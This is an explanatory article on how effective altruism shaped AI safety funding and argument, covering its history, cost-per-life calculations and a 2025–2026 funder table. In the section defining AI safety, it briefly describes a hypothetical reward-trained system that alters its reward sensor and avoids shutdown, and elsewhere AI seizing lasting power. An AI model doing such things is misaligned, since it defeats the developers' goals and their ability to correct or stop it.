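# Effective altruism's influence on AI safety: funding, public explanation and criticism

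## What effective altruism is and how it reached AI

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and the movement around that project. Its supporters give money, choose careers and run charities with that aim. In its early years they mostly paid for health care in poor countries. Many later came to believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, and EA donors and recruits built much of the field of AI safety. In autumn 2026, Trump administration officials attacked the movement by name, and its ideas, until then little known outside universities and the technology industry, became an issue in national politics.

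Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. The founders compared charities by how much good a donation does, since the same sum can save many more lives at one charity than at another. Bednets against malaria are the standard example. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, lists them among the programmes of the charities that GiveWell, an EA-linked evaluator, ranks highest, and cites GiveWell's own estimate that its work has saved about 340,000 lives.

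Effective altruists hold that a stranger's child counts for as much as a neighbour's. They also start without a chosen cause, so they ask whether money should go to cancer at all, whereas a cancer charity looks for the best way to fight it. This openness about causes made it possible for a movement that began with work on malaria and poverty to take up AI.

### Comparing problems

Supporters compare problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much good a full solution would do, so a disease that kills half a million people a year ranks above one that kills five hundred. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into the problem, so one more research team adds more to a field of two teams than to a field of two hundred. Tractability is how far extra effort would reduce the problem. Malaria deaths are more tractable than earthquakes, because bednets reliably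 cut malaria deaths and nobody knows how to stop an earthquake.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered virus that killed everyone would qualify, but a war that killed hundreds of millions and left survivors able to rebuild would not. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* gives a short argument for counting AI among these risks. A machine much more intelligent than people might gain a decisive advantage over them, and people could then no longer correct it if its behaviour were incompatible with human well-being. This could happen even if the machine were not conscious and had no ill will.

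Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. A longtermist might campaign for tighter rules on dangerous pathogens mainly for the sake of people born centuries from now, who will exist only if humanity survives. Critics often use a stronger definition. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines longtermism as the view that far-future effects should dominate decisions, so that a change in the probability of extinction outweighs an improvement such as a new hospital. Someone who holds the weaker view can still vote for the hospital, and an argument against the stronger view does not refute the weaker one.

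AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave lay readers an example of what the research addresses. Developers train some systems by reward, so that the system tries actions and learns to repeat whatever raises a number, such as the score in a video game. In the real world, a capable enough system might find that the best way to raise the number is to alter the sensor that reports it, and then avoid shutdown so that nobody restores the sensor. This would formally solve the problem the developers set, but in a way that is useless or dangerous to them. Tests might miss the danger, because only a highly capable system with access to the real world could do this. Safety researchers look for training methods that avoid this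 behavior.

### Four overlapping groups

Effective altruists, longtermists, rationalists and AI safety workers overlap so much that writers often use one name for all of them. The rationalists are a network around the forum LessWrong and related blogs, and their main interest is better reasoning. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) dates their community to the blog Overcoming Bias, around 2006–07. Rao has blogged alongside them for nearly twenty years and now calls the whole community "the EA formation".

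One person can belong to all four groups, but none of them contains the others. A nurse who gives a tenth of her pay for bednets because children are dying of malaria this year is an effective altruist but need not be a longtermist. Elon Musk is closer to being a longtermist who is not an effective altruist. He called *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's 2022 book on longtermism, "a close match for my philosophy", but he has not joined the effective altruism movement. A LessWrong regular who studies probability and the psychology of error and gives nothing away is a rationalist but hardly an effective altruist.

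For some AI safety workers, the work is simply a good job. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, says that technical safety researchers at some employers start at around $1 million a year, including equity, and that the jobs carry high status. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) An engineer may accept such an offer without any view on charity or the far future. Others fear advanced AI and reject EA outright. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, says the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and wants "humanists" to lead instead.

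### From charity evaluation to AI

Organised worry about AI began before the effective altruism movement existed. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to speed up AI development. He then came to fear that future systems could surpass human intelligence and endanger humanity, and from 2005 the institute, by then in Silicon Valley, concentrated on that danger.

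The charitable strand began separately in 2007, when Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked together at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell to find out which charities achieved the most per dollar. Giving What We Can followed in 2009, and then 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. In 2011 these last two decided to share an umbrella organisation and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism, which also gave the movement a name. The Centre took shape in 2012. William MacAskill's staff page at Forethought, the research group where he now works, lists him as a cofounder of Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the Centre.

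Effective altruism gained large sums through GiveWell, which set up a project called GiveWell Labs to look beyond proven health charities. GiveWell worked on it with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. That partnership led to Open Philanthropy, which became independent of GiveWell and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

GiveWell's early writing on AI was tentative. Its *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* opens with the possibility that people will build systems this century that can do many or even all of the cognitive tasks humans do. GiveWell warned readers that this was a "shallow overview" and had not been checked the way its charity recommendations were. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* has the same opening because the two used to be one organization.

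The decisive step came in May 2016, when Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority that year. He also defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or greater. His companion essay on the philanthropic opportunity then assessed the cause against the movement's criteria.

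Karnofsky considered the risks important because he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and thought that misuse or an accident could then do harm on a global scale. He also considered them neglected, as he found only a few organisations working on them. Most of these had connections to the EA community, and their staff had little contact with mainstream AI research. Tractability had long been his main doubt, since work on a technology perhaps a century away could easily be futile. He changed his mind because he now thought an early arrival more likely, and because conversations with researchers had persuaded him that there were already technical problems worth studying. He explained this change at length in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (Karnofsky, September 2016).

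Parts of Karnofsky's 2016 essay differ from what the movement's later reputation might suggest. He expected AI to do more good than harm, and he thought government regulation at the time would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. What he called a "bet" was mainly an investment of senior staff time, because he saw few grants ready to make.

Karnofsky also listed the risk that he was reasoning in an "echo chamber", with his technical advisers and the EA community reinforcing his views. To test those views, he and his colleagues asked 35 outside researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. But a few prominent researchers who he thought were likely to be highly sceptical declined, and most of those who did talk had spent little time on the question. The exercise went further than most foundations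 would, but it could not settle the worry, because the people best placed to rebut the argument were the most likely to decline.

80,000 Hours had come to the same ranking by then. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) dates AI's place at the top of its list of pressing problems to 2016. In 2025 the organisation changed how it used its staff. It decided to put its active effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI, publish very little new on unrelated subjects, and do less to build the EA community. It conceded that other causes would become more neglected and called the decision a bet that might not pay off, but said that its values, which it traces to effective altruism, had not changed. Until January 2026 the announcement referred to AGI by 2030. The wording is now "within the next decade", because the organisation has come to think AGI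 is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. Also in spring 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' review of the period, it left EV, the charity that had housed it, for two new entities with their own boards.

By October 2025, insiders were debating whether EA still had a purpose of its own. MacAskill wrote that AI safety had become a separate field with its own institutions, and that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on university campuses. Some colleagues regarded EA as a "legacy movement" and were content to see it fade, while others wanted to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He proposed that EA take on the whole transition to a society with AGI, including the possible welfare of AI systems, the character that companies give them, AI-assisted coups and the governance of space. He suggested that perhaps 15% of members should work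 mainly on causes outside the traditional ones for now, rising to 30% or more. MacAskill denies that he has swapped EA for AI. He sees AI less as a cause than as a set of predictions about the world that affect nearly every cause, including global poverty. His account of the movement's decline rests largely on conversations and impressions, and he is not a neutral observer, since he helped found the movement.

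In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, acknowledges that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis in the movement. But he says it is false to say that "EA is AI safety", because global health and development has received much more money for years.

### Who counts as an effective altruist

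Effective altruism has no membership roll, and nobody admits or expels members. It also has no leader or spokesperson, as eNCA notes. Journalists and officials who call a company, a research group or a Senate aide "EA" have to apply some test, and they usually don't say which.

Self-description is the simplest way to identify effective altruists, but it became less reliable after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known EA donor, was later found guilty of fraud. Many people who had called themselves effective altruists switched to "EA-adjacent". One explanation, given in the title of the forum post *EA adjacency as FTX trauma*, is that they were reacting to the collapse. A commenter suggests that people with a view on AI may also drop the label to look unbiased, since listeners discount a forecast that the Yankees will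 win if they know it comes from a Yankees fan. In either case, self-description misses people who dropped the label but kept their convictions.

Another way to decide who counts as an effective altruist is by membership or history, such as whether someone has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, worked for an EA organisation or spoken at an EA conference. These actions leave better records, but this test still counts people however long ago they were involved, and it can easily be extended to people with looser ties. MacAskill quotes a list by Caleb Parikh of people in AI safety who have posted or commented on the EA Forum and are, in Parikh's view, "at the very least EA-adjacent". The list includes Yudkowsky, who was working on AI years before the movement had a name.

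The source of money is easier to check, since large EA-linked funders publish many of their grants. But a grant doesn't show that the recipient shares the funder's philosophy. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, invited AI research proposals with money from Musk and a contribution from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky reports that many strong academics applied. Judged by funding alone, a professor who won one of those grants would be linked to both EA and Musk.

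The remaining test of who belongs to EA is belief, and how well it works depends on which belief is used. The belief that one should do the most good, impartially and on the evidence, is close to the definition of EA. Public arguments more often use the belief that AI may destroy humanity, which is a poor guide to membership. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, far more people than belong to the movement. Olvera writes that many members, even some who work in AI safety, do not think AI will kill everyone.

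Whether Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, counts as an effective altruist depends on the test used. He denies being one, but he has credited an 80,000 Hours programme with steering him towards AI safety, and his organisation has taken grants from Open Philanthropy and from Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation. He shares the movement's fear of human extinction but attacks utilitarianism, a theory that judges acts by the total well-being they produce and that many effective altruists find appealing. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs.

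MIRI is also hard to classify. It predates EA, so it cannot be an offshoot, but it later aligned itself with the movement's aims. Open Philanthropy gave it about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. By 2024 MIRI had concluded that extinction is the default result of further AI development, a much more pessimistic position than that of many effective altruists. The classification of Anthropic, the AI company, depends on whether it is judged by history or self-description. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls it "basically an EA organization" and points to the early involvement in EA of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who now distances himself from the movement.

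## The argument that AI risk is where help does the most good

Many effective altruists believe that an extra dollar or an extra career does more good in AI safety than in any other cause. They reason roughly like this:

1. People count equally, wherever and whenever they live.
2. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction.
3. The problem is neglected: few people work on it, and donors give it little.
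4. Extra work lowers the risk.
5. So an extra dollar or career does more good here than elsewhere.

Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because the premises don't establish how much the risk would fall with extra work. If the effect is tiny, spending the money on bednets still does more good. Supporters address this gap using expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has the same expected value as saving five for certain.

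The estimated benefit of reducing AI risk depends on whose lives are counted. Some supporters count only people alive now, so their argument does not need the claim that people count equally whenever they live. Longtermists also count everyone who will live later if humanity survives.

### Counting only people alive now

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that $1 billion of safety work cuts the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by 1 in 10,000. In expectation it saves 800,000 lives, at $1,250 each. A health charity that saves a life for $5,000 would save 200,000 people with the same money. Safety work is therefore the better buy if it cuts the risk by more than 200,000 in 8 billion, or 1 in 40,000. The general rule is:

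break-even cut in risk = money spent ÷ (people at risk × the charity's cost per life)

The $5,000 figure is realistic. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, the average cost of saving a life in 2022–2024 was $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with cash incentives for vaccination in northern Nigeria and $5,500 with malaria nets. At those prices, the break-even cut is between 1 in 28,000 and 1 in 44,000.

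Saving an additional life may cost more than the average. GiveWell (2021) explains why with a hypothetical charity that spends its first $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, saving a life for every $5,000. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria, where saving a life costs $8,000. To match a charity that saves a life for $8,000, safety work would need to cut the risk by only 1 in 64,000.

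GiveWell calls its figures "extremely rough" and warns readers not to take them literally. Still, researchers can compare deaths among children who received a medicine with deaths among children who did not. Nobody can make such a comparison for AI safety, because there is only one world to observe. The 1 in 10,000 in the example is an assumption, and the conclusion reverses if the true figure is 1 in 100,000.

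That lower figure comes from two supporters of the cause, the Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), who deliberately chose cautious numbers in *The case for strong longtermism*. They assumed at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two minimums gives a 1 in 100,000 reduction in the chance of catastrophe. For the 8 billion people alive now, that comes to 80,000 expected lives saved at $12,500 each, more than twice the price of saving a life with nets.

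A post on the EA Forum, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, gives a far more favourable estimate. It uses Toby Ord's 10% estimate of the existential risk from AI this century and an old 80,000 Hours estimate that an extra $100 million a year would remove about a hundredth of that risk. If the spending lasted thirty years, it would total $3 billion and reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, at a cost of $375 per life saved. GiveWell's figure at the time was $4,500 per life.

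The author nevertheless concluded that the case for putting existential risks first probably depends on counting future people, because the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, which is enough to erase the advantage. A commenter added that even if the estimates are right, the calculation overstates the value of safety work, because many people alive today will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century.

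Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, had reached a similar view two decades earlier. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered a utilitarian who cares only about existing people and others who will exist anyway. Sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from the life of each of the 6 billion people then alive. He judged this loss to be in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing the risk would be very important but would not override everything else.

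Bostrom then added that if there is even a 1% chance that some people alive now will live long enough to enjoy the resources of other stars, they have far more than 40 years to lose. But they also need the technology to arrive before they die of old age. Someone who counts only existing people therefore has a reason to speed up progress as well as to make it safe, and must trade one against the other.

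### Adding future generations

Bostrom thought a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible faces no such trade-off. He supposed that about 10 billion people could live around each of the 10 trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies, so each second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. Avoiding extinction would still matter more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and extinction would lose all of those potential lives. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

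Greaves and MacAskill make a more cautious version of the argument. They believe any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future people is at least 10<sup>24</sup>, a trillion trillion. Because such numbers depend on small chances of space settlement or conscious machines, they repeated the calculation with a "restricted" estimate of 100 trillion, which is 10 billion people a century on Earth for a million years. They cautiously assume that spending $1 billion would reduce the risk from AI by 1 in 100,000. Even on the restricted estimate, that would save an expected billion lives, or one per dollar. They estimate that saving a life with bednets costs about $4,000.

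That result depends almost entirely on AI. Greaves and MacAskill also examined further asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness, but on the restricted estimate both are less effective than bednets. AI safety is 4,000 times as effective as bednets on that estimate, but it is also the case for which they admit having no hard quantitative evidence.

Many people doubt that failing to create a happy person harms anyone. On this view, extinction is bad only for those who die. Greaves and MacAskill reply that after an AI catastrophe, a machine that seized power, or a dictator who used one to make his rule permanent, might govern a vast population for as long as civilisation lasts. Making those lives better matters even to someone who sees no value in adding people. This reply does not apply if the machine kills everyone and nothing conscious takes our place.

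Greaves and MacAskill also concede that the argument fails if future welfare counts for less merely because it is later. At a discount of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count about one twenty-thousandth as much as a life today. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists they cite, 38% agreed with giving future welfare equal weight.

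### How many future people there are to save

David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at the same Oxford institute as Greaves and MacAskill, disputed longtermists' calculations in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). He accepted for the sake of argument that more happy lives are better. His main complaint is that longtermists treat surviving one danger as if it secured the whole future. Humanity has to survive every later century too for people to fill the next billion years. Even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires an extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%.

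The number of lives at stake depends heavily on how long the risk stays high. If the chance of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to last only a few more centuries, however many people the Earth could support. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high level of risk therefore lowers the value of reducing it, because a humanity that survives this century will probably go extinct in a later one.

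Thorstad tested the point on a widely cited estimate of what $250 billion of spending on biosecurity would achieve. In one of the original models, saving a year of human life cost $18 to $50. When Thorstad added a 20% risk of extinction per century and assumed that the spending would lower the risk only in the present century, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. He estimated that the best health charities save a year of life for about $100.

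He also questioned the assumption that 10 billion people will be alive in every future century. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries, and many others are following. Thorstad cited the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who found that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if current trends continue. He doubted that high-fertility groups would reverse the decline, since their birth rates were falling too and many of their descendants would not share their preference for large families.

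The table uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that spending $1 billion would cut the risk by 1 in 100,000, and varies only the number of lives at stake.

| Lives at stake | Assumption | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Only people alive now | $12,500 |
| 30 billion | Only future people, with births continuing to fall | About $3,300 |
| 50 billion | 10 billion lives a century, 20% extinction risk each century | $2,000 |
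| 1 trillion | 10 billion lives a century, 1% extinction risk each century | $100 |
| 100 trillion | Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate | $1 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | Far below one cent |

Under Thorstad's less hopeful assumptions, AI safety costs about as much per life saved as GiveWell's charities, or perhaps half as much. That is a respectable result for a cautious estimate, but the advantage is no longer large enough to outweigh every doubt about the inputs.

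Longtermists can answer that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis and thinks it needs better support. AI is the most likely source of that support, because a superintelligent system that people had made safe might protect them from later dangers. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) criticized only arguments that do not appeal to AI, so his criticism is weakest against people who make AI their priority.

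*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on the EA Forum, defends the priority of existential risk against Thorstad's corrections. Defenders don't need to be confident that humanity will reach lasting safety. A 1% chance of reaching it and then surviving for the million years of the restricted estimate adds a trillion expected lives, which lowers the cost to about $100 per life. But this result depends on a small chance of an enormous benefit, the kind of reasoning many critics distrust most.

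### Tiny probabilities and unknown effects

Greaves and MacAskill give an example of why people distrust expected-value reasoning. You can save a thousand people for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but if you take it, a thousand people will almost certainly die for nothing. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always favours such gambles when the prize is large enough.

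Refusing to bet on tiny chances of enormous payoffs also has a drawback. Suppose the first in a series of bets guarantees a good outcome, and each later bet is very slightly less likely to pay off but offers a far greater prize. Anyone who accepts the first bet and refuses the last must at some point turn down a far greater prize to avoid a very small extra risk. Greaves and MacAskill find that hard to defend, though they regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

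They also point out that 1 in 100,000 is not a tiny probability for a society, since people wear helmets and seat belts against risks of one in a million. A single donor changes the odds far less. If $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, then $10,000 cuts it by 1 in 10 billion, whereas the same gift to a good malaria charity should save about two children. A donor who is unwilling to bet on such odds can reasonably give to the malaria charity, even if a government should fund the safety work.

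Another objection is that nobody can tell what an action will do over centuries. Greaves and MacAskill describe someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. That person might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by force, and would not have known that hastening the scientific revolution was an option. People today may be missing an equally important option.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that unknown effects give no reason to prefer one option if they are as likely to be good as bad. AI safety research has an intended effect, and they think it too pessimistic to say that the research is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse. That is a fair answer to the general worry, but it does not cover specific ways the work could backfire. For example, safety techniques can make AI systems more useful and easier to sell, and so speed up the development that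 safety researchers fear. Bednets also have unknown long-run effects, which Greaves and MacAskill left out of their comparison.

They are more open about how arbitrary their numbers are. Saving a life through safety work would cost $100,000 if the future holds 100 trillion people, the risk from AI is 1 in 100,000, and $1 billion removes only 1 in 100,000 of that risk. They consider this combination of assumptions unreasonable but admit that others disagree. In their conclusion, they name the cost-effectiveness figures, cluelessness and fanaticism as the weakest points in their case.

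### How likely the catastrophe is

The estimated cost of saving a life also depends on the chance of disaster. If Ord's 10% were 1%, and safety work still removed the same fraction of the risk, the forum post's estimate would rise from $375 to $3,750. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 leading AI researchers whose median answer was 5%, but use 0.1% to be cautious. These are judgements about an event with no precedent, and the researchers have no record of successful predictions to show how far to trust them.

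Many accounts of the danger start with a machine that improves itself. Greaves and MacAskill describe a system with human-level ability that designs a better version of itself, which designs a better one still, until the result far exceeds human abilities. In a separate critique of this idea, known as the singularity hypothesis, Thorstad argues that discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones, and that one slow step, such as building chips or running experiments, can hold back the whole process. Computing power may also grow much faster than the intelligence it produces. In his view, the claim that these obstacles will be overcome is extraordinary and needs far more evidence than its supporters have offered.

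AI systems now do part of the work needed to speed up their own development. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that they have begun to do significant amounts of engineering and that Anthropic's coding tool helped build another of the company's products. He admits that people who expected rapid progress made more accurate predictions than he did. The engineering work weakens the claim that AI cannot speed up its own development, but it is harder to say how long the acceleration can continue.

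A catastrophe might not require runaway self-improvement. Greaves and MacAskill also describe an authoritarian state that develops superintelligence first. Its leader could use AI police and soldiers to make rebellion impossible, and could hand power to an AI system with the same goals before dying. The state would need only a long enough lead over other countries, even if its AI had not designed itself. Someone persuaded by Thorstad should therefore lower their estimate of the risk but has no reason to set it at zero.

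### Whether extra work helps

Even a serious danger is a poor cause for donors if they can do nothing about it. Berger worked for years on global health and was at first sceptical that AI safety was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. He writes that by early 2025, more capable models had made it easier to study safety by experiment, and that money and talent, rather than useful research directions, had become the main constraints.

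This is evidence that researchers have found useful things to do. It does not show how much their work lowers the chance of disaster, and the people who know the most have reasons to overestimate that. Those who believe most in the work are the most likely to join the field, and believing in it helps them keep going. The forum post's author says that some people he respects in the field give much higher estimates than his, which he treats with some skepticism. In the comments, he adds that it is unclear whether past efforts, apart from building up the field, have done more good than harm.

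Greaves and MacAskill suggest that donors who doubt every existing project could pay for research into what would work, or save their money until a good opportunity appears. On this view, AI safety is intractable only if nothing available now helps and no amount of research could find anything that does, which would be hard for a critic to show. But saving money for later does little for someone who expects transformative AI within a few years, and it is no reason to fund the projects that exist today.

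### Whether AI safety is still neglected

The case for giving an extra dollar to AI safety was easier to make when the field had little funding. Greaves and MacAskill called neglectedness "crucial" to their argument in 2021, when they knew of only one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year. They were not sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney later argued in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. They left open whether a more expansive form, which would call for much larger investments, is more plausible.

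The same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. If each doubling of spending produces the same reduction in risk, an extra dollar would reduce risk about a thirtieth as much as it did at $30 million a year. That would raise the forum post's estimate from $375 to over $11,000 a life, well above GiveWell's figures. A commenter on that post had guessed that returns might be 10 to 100 times lower after the first billion dollars.

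The calculation is crude because the work has changed. Researchers have more to test as models improve, and less time to test it because progress is faster. The $1 billion is also small compared with what companies spend on making AI more powerful. On present evidence, AI safety is still neglected relative to the size of the possible harm, but much less so relative to other charities, since GiveWell's grants for 2026 should come to about the same amount.

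In AI safety, people are now harder to find than money. Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is staff time and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. The argument is therefore stronger for a talented researcher choosing a career than for a small donor choosing a charity.

### The complaint that AI has displaced global poverty

Some critics fear that this reasoning will take money from the people effective altruism first set out to help. The 2020 essay *Against longtermism* warned that a longtermist could "squash funding for any charitable cause whatsoever" by "fiddling with the numbers". A large enough guess about the future will outweigh any number of children saved from malaria, and nobody can show that the guess is wrong. The author thought this could destroy the movement.

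Recent spending does not fit that prediction. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to them over the previous decade. GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025, and its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) predicts a total of around $1 billion or more for 2026. In August Coefficient Giving announced its largest grant ever, $212 million towards a $276 million programme of bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its largest AI safety grant was $160 million.

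AI is part of the reason for the increase. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the foundation expects much more money for global health in the coming years and wants to help charities grow in time to use it. Much of that money depends on what it calls "extremely volatile assets". The foundation does not name these assets, though Berger wrote in March that the AI boom seemed likely to produce a surge of new giving. The foundation also thinks that AI, if all goes well, could make the world so much richer that poor countries will need less aid later, which is a reason to give sooner.

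The commitment is a weaker answer to the critics than its size suggests. Coefficient Giving calls it a "one-off surge" and warns that the expected money may never arrive. We also can't tell from it what would have happened without spending on AI safety. Berger acknowledges that the foundation still faces some zero-sum choices between its causes. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion spent on AI safety might have saved up to 200,000 people if it had bought nets or vaccines instead.

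People are harder to replace than grants. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a graduate called Adam who can train as a development economist or an AI safety researcher, and their argument favours AI safety. *Against longtermism* singles out this passage. Since its shift towards AGI, 80,000 Hours has steered people like Adam towards AI safety. GiveWell, meanwhile, has doubled its research team to 79 in two years and is still hiring.

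## Who pays for AI safety research and advocacy

One foundation, Coefficient Giving, supplies most of the money that donors give to AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a small platform that also makes grants, lists thirteen funders as of 1 November 2026. Together they gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the expected 2026 total.

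Whether this means AI safety runs on "EA money" depends on how the phrase is defined. A narrow count includes only funds run by EA organisations. A middle count adds donors and grantmakers with a history in the movement. A wide count includes anyone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, whatever they think of EA. The amounts in the table come from Manifund. The last column gives the narrowest count that each funder fits, which is a judgement based on the funders' histories, not Manifund's label.

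| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Narrowest count that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Middle |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Wide |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Middle |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Middle |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | Unclear |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Middle |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Middle |
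| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Unclear |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Wide |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Middle |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 | Unclear |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Middle |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Narrow |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

On the narrow count, EA pays for about 0.2% of the total in both 2025 and 2026. On the middle count, it pays for 96% in 2025 and 77% in 2026. Critics who say EA funds most of AI safety and defenders who say EA organisations barely fund it can therefore both be right, depending on which count they use.

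### Placing the funders

Only the Transformative AI Fund meets the narrow definition. EA Funds, which is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, launched it in August 2026 to replace the Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre had started in 2017. The old fund gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, mostly in small grants, but only $1.2 million in 2025. Its outgoing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects.

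Coefficient Giving is the main reason the middle count is so high. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, writes that the organization's founders and many early employees were sympathetic to effective altruism. Berger, the chief executive, told Smith that the label has "a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside the movement. But he called the movement's goal of helping others through reason and evidence "pretty core" to the foundation's work, and said the foundation still funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

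Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors, so most of the money listed in its row is theirs. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded it in 2018. Longview is now closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which began as the Longtermism Fund, a joint project with Giving What We Can. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, pays for work on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. One of its four founders, Jonas Vollmer, used to run EA Funds.

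The Survival and Flourishing Fund is harder to classify as an effective altruist funder. Its original donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, became interested in AI risk through Yudkowsky's writing before effective altruism had a name, so it is at least as reasonable to associate him with the rationalists. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI, off-switches and certificates for data centres, which need campaigners as well as researchers. In 2026 Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Coefficient Giving, joined him and provided $29 million of the $63 million that the fund recommended in its main round. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, a new grant scheme from the organisation that runs LessWrong.

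Three funders have no clear tie to effective altruism. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from large AI companies and their employees. A former BlackRock portfolio manager started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, finances the GTR fund. Moving all three into the middle count would raise its 2026 share from 77% to 85%.

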